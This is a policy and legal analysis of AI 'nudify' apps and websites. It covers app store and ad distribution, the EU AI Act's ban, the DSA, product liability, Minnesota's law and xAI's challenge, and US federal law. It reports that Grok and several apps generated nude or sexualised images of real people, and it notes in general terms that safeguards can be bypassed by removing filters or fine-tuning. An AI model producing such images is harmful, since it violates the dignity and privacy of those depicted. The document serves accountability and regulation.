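Autocomplete can supply search terms that a user hadn't thought of. When the researchers typed only "AI NS", Apple suggested "image to video ai nsfw", which led to several nudify apps. Apple's suggestions led to nine such apps, and Google's to two. Apple suggested nothing for "nudify", so it had apparently blocked suggestions for the most obvious word.

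By October, both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", and Apple had also blocked "AI NSFW". The Tech Transparency Project still found 135 apps through other terms, such as "face swap" and "AI try on". Blocking search terms is worth doing because it stops the stores from helping people who openly look for apps to undress someone, but the apps remain available to anyone who uses other terms.

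### Whether a store could test what apps produce

A store approves an app before the public uses it, but many of these apps send pictures to a server, and the developer can change what the server allows after approval without submitting anything to the store. Apple calls this "bait-and-switch". On this view, it is unreasonable to hold a store responsible for pictures that it never sees and that the approved version might have refused to make.

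However, the researchers needed only one artificial photograph and a sentence such as "remove all clothes" to find dozens of these apps. They did not use disguised prompts or paid subscriptions. If a store had 5,000 photo and video apps to check, spending ten minutes on each four times a year would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly the work of two full-time employees. The store could start with the apps that people install after searching for "undress", which it can identify from its own records.

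Uncensored AI, a small app that came up in Apple's search results for "undress", had barely been tested. It sent pictures to xAI's Grok and returned a topless image. Its developer in Tokyo said "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content", then tightened the settings and kept using Grok. A ten-minute test by the developer, Apple or xAI would have revealed the problem. Testing only Grok's own app would have missed it, because that app refused similar requests.

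Age ratings have the same weakness, because both stores base them on developers' own descriptions of their apps. Of the nudify apps found in April, 31 were rated suitable for minors. Google said the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on its store.

The objection does hold for disguised apps, which a store can find only by going back to them as an ordinary customer and sometimes paying. A few test pictures can't prove that a filter always works, so a store can reasonably be held responsible for running repeated, documented tests, but not for every picture an approved app makes.

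### Web search

In November 2025, Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps in either store specifically aimed at making nude material, and thought the stores had successfully banned them. Two months later, the Tech Transparency Project published its first list of apps that could undress people. They can both be right, because Offlimits looked for apps made for that purpose, while the Tech Transparency Project also counted general editors and face-swap apps that could do it. But an app such as Magic AI seems to fit Offlimits' definition too.

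Offlimits easily found nudify websites, and Google's first results included pages that compared and promoted them. In 2024 Google promised to remove links to such sites from its search results at scale or push them far down, but research by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar found it lagging, according to The Fuller Project, a newsroom that reports on women.

Search results can also outlast the material they point to. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, used a Google search tool to search 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found eight members, all women, in manipulated sexual images that were still online. For 26 members, Google still listed pages on domains that had since disappeared, for example after authorities seized them. Anyone searching for the politician could still see her name connected with the images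 after they were gone.

Twenty-two members appeared on "gateway" sites, which place links to nudify tools beside a politician's portrait and biography. These groups overlap, since the study found 50 affected members in all. A gateway site may contain no fakes, so a rule that covers only existing images would not apply to it. Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines automatically remove every result for a seized domain, which would be simple because nobody has to judge individual pages.

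### Advertising on Meta

Social networks bring nudify sites customers who weren't searching for them. In the first two weeks of 2025, the newsletter Faked Up counted more than 8,000 ads for the nudify service CrushAI on Meta's platforms. About nine in ten visits to CrushAI's sites came from Facebook or Instagram, so safeguards at Meta could have reached most of this one service's traffic.

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind CrushAI, in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising. Meta said the company had kept placing advertisements after Meta repeatedly removed them. An advertiser can open new accounts, change the web address and use pictures that look harmless, so a review of the advertisement alone is easy to evade. A review that also followed the link and tested the product would be harder to evade, for the same reason as in an app store.

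The lawsuit had limited effect on other advertisers. Meta also blocks searches for "nudify", but AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* cites research by Indicator, a publication on digital deception, showing that the problem remained widespread. In July 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported that thousands of advertisements for nudify apps carried the name of GatherOne, one of Meta's main advertising partners in China. An agency like that is easier to hold responsible than individual advertising accounts, because it could lose its ongoing business with Meta.

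### The companies that keep nudify websites running

In July 2025 Indicator examined 85 nudify sites. Amazon or Cloudflare supplied hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 54 used Google's sign-in button. Indicator estimated that 18 of the sites had earned between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in six months. The widely quoted "$36 million a year" comes from the upper figure. The estimate shows that the business is profitable, but its sevenfold range leaves the amount uncertain.

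Large suppliers have good control over their own services, but many of these suppliers are easy to replace. After WIRED asked in 2024 about login buttons on nudify sites, Apple and Discord said they had removed the developers' accounts. The sites could still offer Google's button or ask for an email address.

Card networks are harder to replace, as Civitai's ban on models of real people showed. Losing card payments reduces the income that pays for servers and advertisements, and a site that runs on free trials alone would probably not last long. But the loss doesn't prevent the first abusive pictures, because nudify services typically give a few away to anyone with an email address (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

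In August 2024, San Francisco city attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 of the most popular sites, which together had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, according to his office, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and leave the business. A site that blocks only Californians can still serve users elsewhere, including those who want pictures of women in California.

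Closing a nudify site doesn't affect the model behind it. The Next Web makes this point about Hugging Face's Spaces, small applications that run models in the browser. AI Forensics found that only 3 percent of the Spaces it audited moderated their output. People who used a closed nudify site may find the same capability in a Space with a harmless name.

### The first day of the EU ban

On 2 December 2026 the European Union banned AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, written for Indicator, Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still accessible from Germany and Italy that morning. The ranking used traffic estimates from the analytics company Similarweb.

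Reports attribute the count to different organisations. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) credits Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, with research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. Grüne (2026), a press release from the Austrian Greens, names both Agora and Indicator. They appear to report a single count rather than confirm it independently, since Shultz also holds a fellowship at Agora. The report dated 3 December describes the situation on the afternoon of 2 December.

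The researchers also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated photograph of a woman. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing her without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The woman didn't exist, so the test didn't violate anyone's consent. The sites mostly relied on checkboxes and pop-up warnings to establish consent. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest giving regulators full access to how the sites process photographs, or legally protecting tests that use real, donated pictures.

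The sites still relied on mainstream companies, including Cloudflare and Google. At least two sites sent photographs to a model labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. The platform behind one site was advertising on Meta.

One day is too short to judge a ban, but it is enough to show that a ban doesn't by itself take a service offline. The one site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law, so its operator may have had more reason than the others to fear a European regulator. Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, according to the Greens' press release.

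On the same day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping nudify tools off their services. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* describes app stores as often the main way people reach these tools. That may be true, but nobody has published a count of the images made through apps and through websites, and the ten leading websites received more than 38 million visits in October. Of those visits, 6.3 million came from the EU, so a site with a typical share of EU visitors could block them all and keep about five-sixths of its visits.

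## Who answers under European Union law

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on nudify tools to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Some of the companies behind a fake nude may be neither providers nor deployers.

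### What the ban covers

Point (ba) of Article 5(1) prohibits supplying or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's consent. The consent must be explicit and specific to that picture or recording. Posting a holiday photo is not consent to a nude version of it, and a stranger can't consent on the person's behalf by ticking a box.

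Point (bb) prohibits systems that generate CSAM, as an earlier directive defines it. National law may allow some people to produce such material, such as police investigators or people testing whether a system complies.

The regulation's recitals, the numbered paragraphs before its articles, are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the law. Recital 12 limits point (ba) to pictures that show the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts or sexually explicit activity. Many of the Grok pictures that caused the scandal showed women in bikinis, so they would probably fall outside the ban. Pictures of invented people and cartoonish bodies also fall outside it.

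The AI Act's ban covers a sexually explicit recording in a cloned voice, but not a cloned voice asking for a bank transfer. For recordings outside the ban, the Act relies on transparency. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that providers must put a machine-readable mark on synthetic output, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. Neither rule requires a voice cloning service to check for the speaker's consent.

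Under paragraph 1b, an edit doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of "any depicted intimate parts" nor changes the nature of a sexual act. Swapping a colleague's face onto a stranger's nude body leaves the body unchanged, so an app developer could argue that the ban doesn't apply.

The argument is weak. The colleague was clothed in her own photo and appears nude in the result, and point (ba) covers generating a picture as well as manipulating one. Recital 12's examples of permitted edits are changing the background and adjusting the brightness. It also treats a depiction as realistic even if the body doesn't match the person's real one. But no court has ruled on this yet.

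### When a provider breaks the ban

Paragraph 1a bars a provider from supplying a system in two situations. One is when the system's **intended purpose** is to make the forbidden material. A site that advertises undressing women meets this condition, whatever its terms of service say about consent. Recital 12 allows for a service that makes intimate pictures of consenting adults, but the service should reliably collect consent from the person depicted and be able to prove it.

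The other situation covers dual-use systems, and all of these conditions must hold:

1. The forbidden output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features.
2. Getting that output doesn't require "significant technical modification".
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

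The first condition seems to exclude a single freak result. It doesn't depend on what the developer knew, so the Tokyo developer who had no idea that its app could make topless pictures probably couldn't use its ignorance as a defence.

The second condition matters most for models that people can change. Typing a clever prompt is clearly not a technical modification. Switching off a separate output checker takes one small change to the code, which is hard to call significant. Fine-tuning is less clear, because it changes the model itself but can take only minutes, and a user who downloads someone else's LoRA doesn't have to train anything. The regulation gives no measure of significance, whether in time, skill or computing power.

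Under the third condition, a good filter at launch isn't enough if the provider ignores later reports of abuse.

The rule for deployers is narrower. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image editor for shoe advertisements does not break the ban, even if the editor produces a nude by accident.

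### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Article 5 doesn't define "adequate". Recital 12 suggests measures a provider could use: data cleaning, refusal training, prompt and output controls, content filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and a way for people to report material and have the provider act on it. Only a company that trains the model can clean its training data or teach it to refuse, but whoever runs the model can use most of the other measures.

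Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material. This is a weaker standard than the article's, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" such material. A filter that stops 99 percent of abusive requests lets through 10,000 of every million, and neither text specifies whether that is acceptable.

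A regulator can decide the easy cases by comparing a model with its competitors. In January, Grok carried out most of the Reuters prompts while its rivals refused them, so a regulator could have shown that Grok's safeguards were well below the state of the art. Open-weight models are harder to judge because even the best available safeguards may not reduce abuse "sufficiently" once people fine-tune the models.

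AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, had raised several of these problems while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating. In the organisation's policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported a ban but argued that no provider can guarantee that users won't get around its safeguards. They wanted liability only for companies without adequate safeguards, and no ban on systems whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass. They also wanted anyone who strips a model's safeguards, rather than the model's original maker, to answer for the result, and warned against overregulating open-source development.

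The final text addresses much of this criticism. Providers of dual-use systems break the ban only if their safeguards fall short, and under recital 12, they are expected to foresee circumvention only where it needs no significant technical modification. When users do get around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system and how it was released, with "open-source releases" named as an example. A company that has published its weights presumably wouldn't have to patch other people's copies, but it might have to release a safer version.

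This explicit allowance for open source applies to correction after release. The recital says only that safeguards before release should be reasonable for the specific system, so a maker can't assume that an open licence lowers the standard for filtering its data.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann also wanted apps to disclose which models they use and to get people's consent before editing pictures of them, with exceptions for art and satire. The ban includes no such general duties. Disclosure would have helped regulators trace an unsafe app to its underlying model.

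### The ban applied to five parties

According to Recital 97 of the original Act, an AI model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The ban refers to systems. No court has applied the ban yet, so "settled" in this table means only that the wording is clear.

| Party | Likely position under the ban | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swap app developer with no filter | In breach as a provider | Nearly settled, apart from the argument about paragraph 1b |
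| Maker of an open-weight image model | Outside for the weights alone, inside for any app it supplies | Inference for the weights, settled for the app |
| LoRA author | Outside when only sharing the file | Inference |
| Model-hosting site | Outside for storing files, inside for a generator it offers under its own name | Inference for storage, settled for the generator |
| User | Outside if the use is purely personal | The exemption is settled, its limits are not |

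**The face-swap app** meets all the conditions for a dual-use system. Developers can foresee that people will upload nude pictures, and the unsafe apps in Daffalla and colleagues' audit put faces on such pictures without the app being modified. A nudity filter is cheap and widely available, so leaving it out is hard to defend as reasonable. The Act applies to anyone who supplies a system in the EU, so a developer in India or China has the same duty as one in Poland.

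The hardest question is whether **the maker of an open-weight model** has to comply. Read literally, the ban doesn't cover a file of weights, because the file is a model rather than a system. But recital 12 mentions data cleaning, refusal training and open-source releases, which suggests the legislators had model makers in mind. Many makers also publish ready-to-run software with the weights, and a regulator could treat the package as a system. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to practices that Article 5 prohibits.

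If the ban does apply to such a package, a maker that relies on a removable checker would risk liability, because removing the checker hardly counts as a significant modification. The maker would have a much better case if it had filtered its training data and trained the model not to generate nudity.

**A LoRA author** supplies an even smaller part of a system. Placing something on the EU market also requires commercial activity, which can include supplying it for free, but a hobbyist who uploads a file at no charge may fall outside the law for that reason too. Someone who trains LoRAs on commission is clearly in business, but still sells files, not systems. An author who puts the same LoRA behind a chatbot and charges for nude pictures supplies a complete system, so can't make that argument.

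This leaves a gap in what AlgorithmWatch asked for. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and builds an app on it is responsible for the app, but the ban may not cover someone who only publishes the modified model.

A site that only hosts other people's models is probably not their provider, because it neither develops them nor supplies them under its own name. A site that also runs the models in the browser, as Civitai does with its image generator, supplies its own system and needs safeguards for it.

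**A user** who turns a colleague's photo into a fake nude at home is the person most directly to blame, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes such pictures for a business is a deployer and breaks the ban. Courts haven't decided whether abusing another person can count as purely personal. Where the Act doesn't cover the user, the case falls to national criminal law. An EU directive on violence against women, which member states must implement by June 2027, requires them to criminalise making some sexual deepfakes, but only when the maker also shares them publicly.

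Michael McNamara, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the law, said of the ban on AI nudification apps that "we are stopping it at source" (Kitson 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The ban does apply before a picture is made, because it covers the app that makes it, but it is still unclear whether it also covers the model inside the app.

### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky explains that the higher figure is the limit for most companies, while the lower one applies to small and medium-sized enterprises. Those just above that size, which EU law calls small mid-caps, get no such discount for this offence. These examples use invented turnovers:

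| Company | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small app developer | €2 million | €140,000 | €140,000 |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| Large technology company | €10 billion | €700 million | €700 million |

The lower cap on fines keeps a fine from automatically bankrupting a careless small developer. It also makes fines a weaker deterrent for a small but very profitable nudify business, which might keep most of its income even after paying the maximum, so an order to withdraw the product matters more there.

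Which regulator investigates depends on who owns each layer. The European Union gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, exclusive power over most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. Grok on X should therefore fall to the AI Office, while a face-swap app built on another company's model falls to a national authority. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office can ask the office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

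The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order changes. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover until a company complies.

The European Commission says people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. It published draft guidelines on the ban the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The final guidelines could clarify what "adequate" and "significant" mean, but the Commission's existing guidelines on Article 5 are not binding, and its guidance leaves the final interpretation to the Court of Justice.

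No fine or withdrawal order appears to have followed in the first three days, when most of the largest nudify sites were still reachable. The Commission questioned app stores, Google Search and Meta under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

### When a fine-tuner takes over the provider's duties

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models directly. Their makers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, as Black Forest Labs did for FLUX 3. Makers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. Only makers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must assess and reduce wider dangers.

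A fine-tuner can become the provider of a general-purpose model if it changes an existing one enough. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, describes as non-binding but a good indication of how regulators will act, set a threshold in computing power. The fine-tuner becomes a provider if

C(fine-tuning) > ⅓ × C(original training),

where C is the number of arithmetic operations. If the fine-tuner can't find out the original figure, it can use a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The new provider's duties cover only its modification.

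Training a LoRA takes far less computing power than this threshold. If a graphics card performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and the training takes 15 minutes, the total is 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, and it would take about 370,000 such runs to reach the fallback figure. Computing power is a reasonable measure of who has made something like a new model, but a very poor measure of who has made a model dangerous to a particular woman.

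The Commission's later answers to common questions on these duties also refer to how much a model is modified and to operational control over the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. A company that fine-tunes on a large scale should therefore check the current guidance before relying on the one-third rule. For everyone else the threshold hardly matters, because crossing it brings duties to document a model, while the ban on nudifiers applies to systems of any size.

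Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider responsible for a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or medical devices, if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new one. After the 2026 amendments, that help includes technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The original provider can avoid the duty to help by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

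Image editors and face-swap apps aren't normally high-risk, so Article 25 seldom applies to NCII. A model maker that knows which prompts defeat its safeguards has no duty under Article 25 to tell the developer of a face-swap app, even though the information would help the developer. The developer can ask for it in a contract, but someone who downloads free weights has nobody to negotiate with. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists Commission guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, which should clarify how far Article 25 extends.

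### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs companies that store or spread other people's material. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann supported the new ban partly because the DSA covers the spread of abusive content but not the tools that produce it.

A hosting company isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, provided it acts promptly once it finds out. It must give people a way to report such material, but the law can't impose a general duty to monitor everything it stores. A model-hosting site that ignores a clear report about a LoRA can therefore lose this protection, though a claimant still needs some other law that makes the file illegal.

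A sexual sample image of a real woman will often be illegal. If a LoRA has only non-sexual sample images, someone has to show that the file itself breaks image-rights, privacy or other law, which is harder. The system also depends on reports, and a woman can't report a file she can't find because it has no description.

Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have wider duties once the Commission designates them as "very large". They must assess the systemic risks they pose, including gender-based violence, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The penalty can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In December, the Commission used these rules to ask the companies whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and how they stopped users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

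These duties suit a store better than liability for each picture would. A risk assessment that omitted nudify apps after three published investigations would be hard to defend. Smaller hosting sites have no comparable duty to look for the problem.

The DSA and the AI Act overlap for Grok on X. Regulators will look first at the risk assessment that X must make under the DSA, but the AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act's nudifier ban. Regulators must take into account any earlier fines for the same conduct.

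### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Fines go to public budgets rather than to victims. The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, may help some of them claim compensation. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, even without proof of carelessness.

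The victim doesn't have to be a customer, so the woman whose colleague used the app could sue its developer. But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, property damage and data loss. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a woman diagnosed with depression after a fake nude of her circulated might qualify. Humiliation and loss of privacy alone would require a claim under another law. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money someone wired after hearing a cloned voice.

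She would also have to show that the app was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A product is defective if, given its foreseeable use, it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An app that breaks the nudifier ban seems likely to qualify, though courts haven't yet decided whether the ban counts as a product safety requirement for this purpose. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses.

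Several layers may have to pay:

- **The app developer** is the manufacturer of the finished product.
- **The base-model maker** can be liable as the maker of a defective component, if the developer built the model into the app and the model made the app defective. It can defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the app's design, for example because the developer left out a filter.
- **A fine-tuner** who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer of the modified version.
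- **An app store** can be liable in limited cases, such as when it presents the app as its own, or when nobody in the EU can be held responsible and the store doesn't name a supplier within a month of the victim's request.

If more than one company is liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. She may therefore choose the model maker, because it has money, even if the developer could have prevented the picture for far less. A licence that disclaims liability doesn't bind her.

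The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who shares a model under a free licence therefore isn't liable under it, but a company that builds the model into a paid app is liable for the app, including defects that came from the model. Black Forest Labs would find it harder to use the exemption. Its non-commercial licence for FLUX.2 [dev] isn't a free-software licence, and although it released the smallest models under Apache 2.0, a court could treat that release as part of its business of selling access to larger ones.

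## Who answers under United States law, and laws elsewhere that name each layer

Under EU law, a company whose image editor makes a fake nude of someone can defend itself by showing that its safeguards were adequate. Minnesota's nudification law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, offers no such defence. A federal appeals court suspended enforcement on 2 October, but the law is still the most direct American attempt to hold toolmakers responsible for fake nudes. Most state and federal deepfake laws penalise the people who use the tools (Levy and Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning ‘nudification’ technology*).

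### What Minnesota's law covers

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* applies when a tool alters or generates a picture or video to show an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show. The result must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to the person depicted.

The list of intimate parts comes from Minnesota's criminal code and includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. Many of Grok's bikini pictures probably fall outside the EU ban but could fall within Minnesota's. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law applies when a tool puts a fully clothed person into a Speedo, but not when a swimmer wore one in the original photo.

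The face swap from the earlier example is also a simpler case here. It shouldn't matter that the stranger was nude from the start, because the colleague was clothed in her own photo and viewers would think the nude body in the result was hers.

Consent makes no difference. An app's owner breaks the law even if a woman uses the app on a photo of herself.

The main duty falls on anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service. They must not let users access, download or use it to nudify a picture, or nudify one for them. This plainly covers the developer of a face-swap app with no filter, and it also covers a company that runs an image model for customers. The text has no exception for requests that arrive through somebody else's app, so a developer and its model supplier could both be liable for the same picture.

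A model-hosting site would be liable for a generator that runs in the browser. Its liability for storing a LoRA is doubtful, because the user only downloads the file there and makes the picture elsewhere with other software. An app store owns the store but not the apps, so the main duty doesn't seem to apply to it either. But the law also forbids anyone to advertise or promote a nudifying tool, and that ban would cover the paid placements that the Tech Transparency Project found in both stores. The person who asks for the picture isn't liable under this law.

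#### Whether the skill exemption spares open weights

The maker of an open-weight model doesn't control downloaded copies. But it may still own the software, and the text requires ownership or control, not both.

The law exempts any tool that requires the user's "technical skill", which it defines as the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" in directing or controlling the output. The Attorney General's Office gives Photoshop as an example. Photoshop now has generative features, so the exemption might cover its brushes but not those features.

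Installing an open-weight model takes some skill, but not the kind the definition describes, and once the model is running, the user may only have to type a sentence. Someone who selects photographs and trains a LoRA exercises more judgement over the output, so the model's maker has a better claim to the exemption if the model can't produce the nude picture without such training. Anyone who publishes the finished LoRA with a one-click program has a much weaker claim, because the next user needs hardly any skill. No court has decided either point.

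#### Penalties and early effects

The person depicted can sue for up to three times her actual damages, including those for mental anguish, plus punitive damages and legal fees. She can sue if either she or the defendant lives in Minnesota. The attorney general can also seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and that money goes to services for crime victims.

At the maximum rate, penalties for the 45 sexualised pictures that Reuters obtained from Grok in its first January test would total $22.5 million if all met the definition. A developer with assets of $2 million could pay for only four pictures, so the threat of further penalties would not deter it.

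Minnesota's anti-nudification law seems to have changed Grok's behavior before any court tested the law. xAI said it would suspend features for Minnesota users to avoid fines, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). When a local television station tried several tools after the law took effect, Grok refused, but some other apps still made explicit images (FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*). This fits the economics of judgment-proof parties, because the company with the most to lose complied quickly while some smaller ones did not.

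### xAI's challenge

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026) reports that the bill passed the House 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0. The governor signed it on 7 May, and xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect.

xAI accepts that the state may stop people from distributing fake nudes of real people without their consent. It argues that this law goes much further and violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The law covers pictures that the person agreed to or made herself, treats parts of the body that people show on a beach as intimate, and penalises companies that have tried in good faith to block such pictures. It has no general exception for journalism, medicine or art. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, a test that requires the state to use the least restrictive means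 that would work. It suggests relying on Minnesota's existing deepfake law and the federal Take It Down Act.

The Attorney General's Office replies that the law regulates a tool, not speech. It quotes a ruling on software that breaks copyright locks, in which the judges compared selling the software to selling lock picks to people who break into bookshops, which isn't speech even though the shops sell books. The office also argues that the alternatives act too late, because someone first has to find the picture or identify the person who made it. It cites testimony that more than half of victims don't know who did it.

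The comparison with lock picks suits a site that only undresses people in images, but it is less convincing for a general image generator, whose users may also make political cartoons. The office's brief is inconsistent on satire. It says that a satirical picture of a shirtless politician is acceptable if made in a program such as Photoshop, then says that the law exempts all parody because reasonable viewers wouldn't believe it. If all parody were exempt, it wouldn't matter which program people used.

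Consent is a more serious difficulty for the state. The office says an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the law couldn't make an exception for verified consent, as the EU does. An exception might help few people in practice, since hardly any of the Grok users Fontana and colleagues studied said the picture showed themselves.

xAI's own evidence helps the state on one point. The company described image editing as a feature that it can switch off selectively, so compliance is at least feasible for a hosted service.

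#### The rulings so far

| 2026 | Court | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | District court | Refused a temporary restraining order | xAI had waited almost three months |
| 4 September | District court | Refused a preliminary injunction | Delay, no irreparable harm, public interest |
| By 9 September | District court | Refused an injunction during the appeal | Much the same |
| 2 October | Eighth Circuit appeals court | Granted an injunction during the appeal | None given |

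In August the Justice Department filed a statement in the case. It took no position on the injunction but argued that the Minnesota law goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI nudification, concluding that suspending it would harm the state and the public far more than enforcing it would harm xAI (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He didn't assess whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A few days later he also refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026).

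The Eighth Circuit then granted an injunction in a single sentence, pausing Minnesota's AI nudification ban during xAI's appeal, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which cites CBS Minnesota. Judges usually grant such an injunction when they think the appeal has a reasonable chance, but the court gave no reasons, so it is unclear which of xAI's arguments persuaded it. The court does not appear to have decided the appeal itself by early December.

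The injunction may not protect other companies. xAI's original motion asked the court to bar enforcement only against xAI, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), although news reports, including MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), describe the whole law as on hold. The injunction also may not stop a victim from suing, because the attorney general is the only defendant.

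Texas chose a narrower rule in 2025. Levy and Ortutay report that a site or app owner there is liable if it knew the person hadn't consented, or if it fails to take the picture down promptly after learning of it. This rule avoids part of xAI's objection, but a developer that never asks about consent will seldom know it is missing.

### The Take It Down Act

One of the two main parts of the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, according to the Congressional Research Service. Someone who makes a fake nude but doesn't publish it doesn't commit this offence.

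The other part requires "covered platforms" to let people report such images. After a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any duplicates. A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC (2026) enforces these duties and has accepted complaints about platforms since the deadline of 19 May 2026.

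The Act mainly defines a covered platform as one that "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content" (quoted in Nelson Mullins, 2025). The definition also includes services that regularly publish or make available non-consensual intimate images as part of their business. A nudify site with a public gallery should meet this definition, but a site that returns each picture privately to one customer could argue that it publishes nothing.

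The FTC has drafted a warning letter for nudify services. In it, the agency objects that the service has no process for requesting removal, but says this isn't a formal finding of a violation. A nudify site could meet that objection by adding a reporting form and keep generating fake nude images of people.

### Section 230 and generated pictures

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. A service gets no protection for information it helped create or develop.

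A hosting site can therefore rely on Section 230 if a victim sues it under state law over a LoRA that a user uploaded. An app store that lists another company's app, or a social network that runs an advertisement for it, probably can too. Minnesota's law leaves these protections unchanged, so its ban on promoting nudify tools may apply to the advertiser but not to the company that shows the advertisement.

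A generated picture is harder to classify under Section 230. The user provides the photograph and the prompt, but the company's model produces a nude body that was in neither. The better view seems to be that the company has created at least part of the picture and loses the law's protection. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 doesn't protect what AI generates, but his remark doesn't bind any court. No federal appeals court appears to have settled the question.

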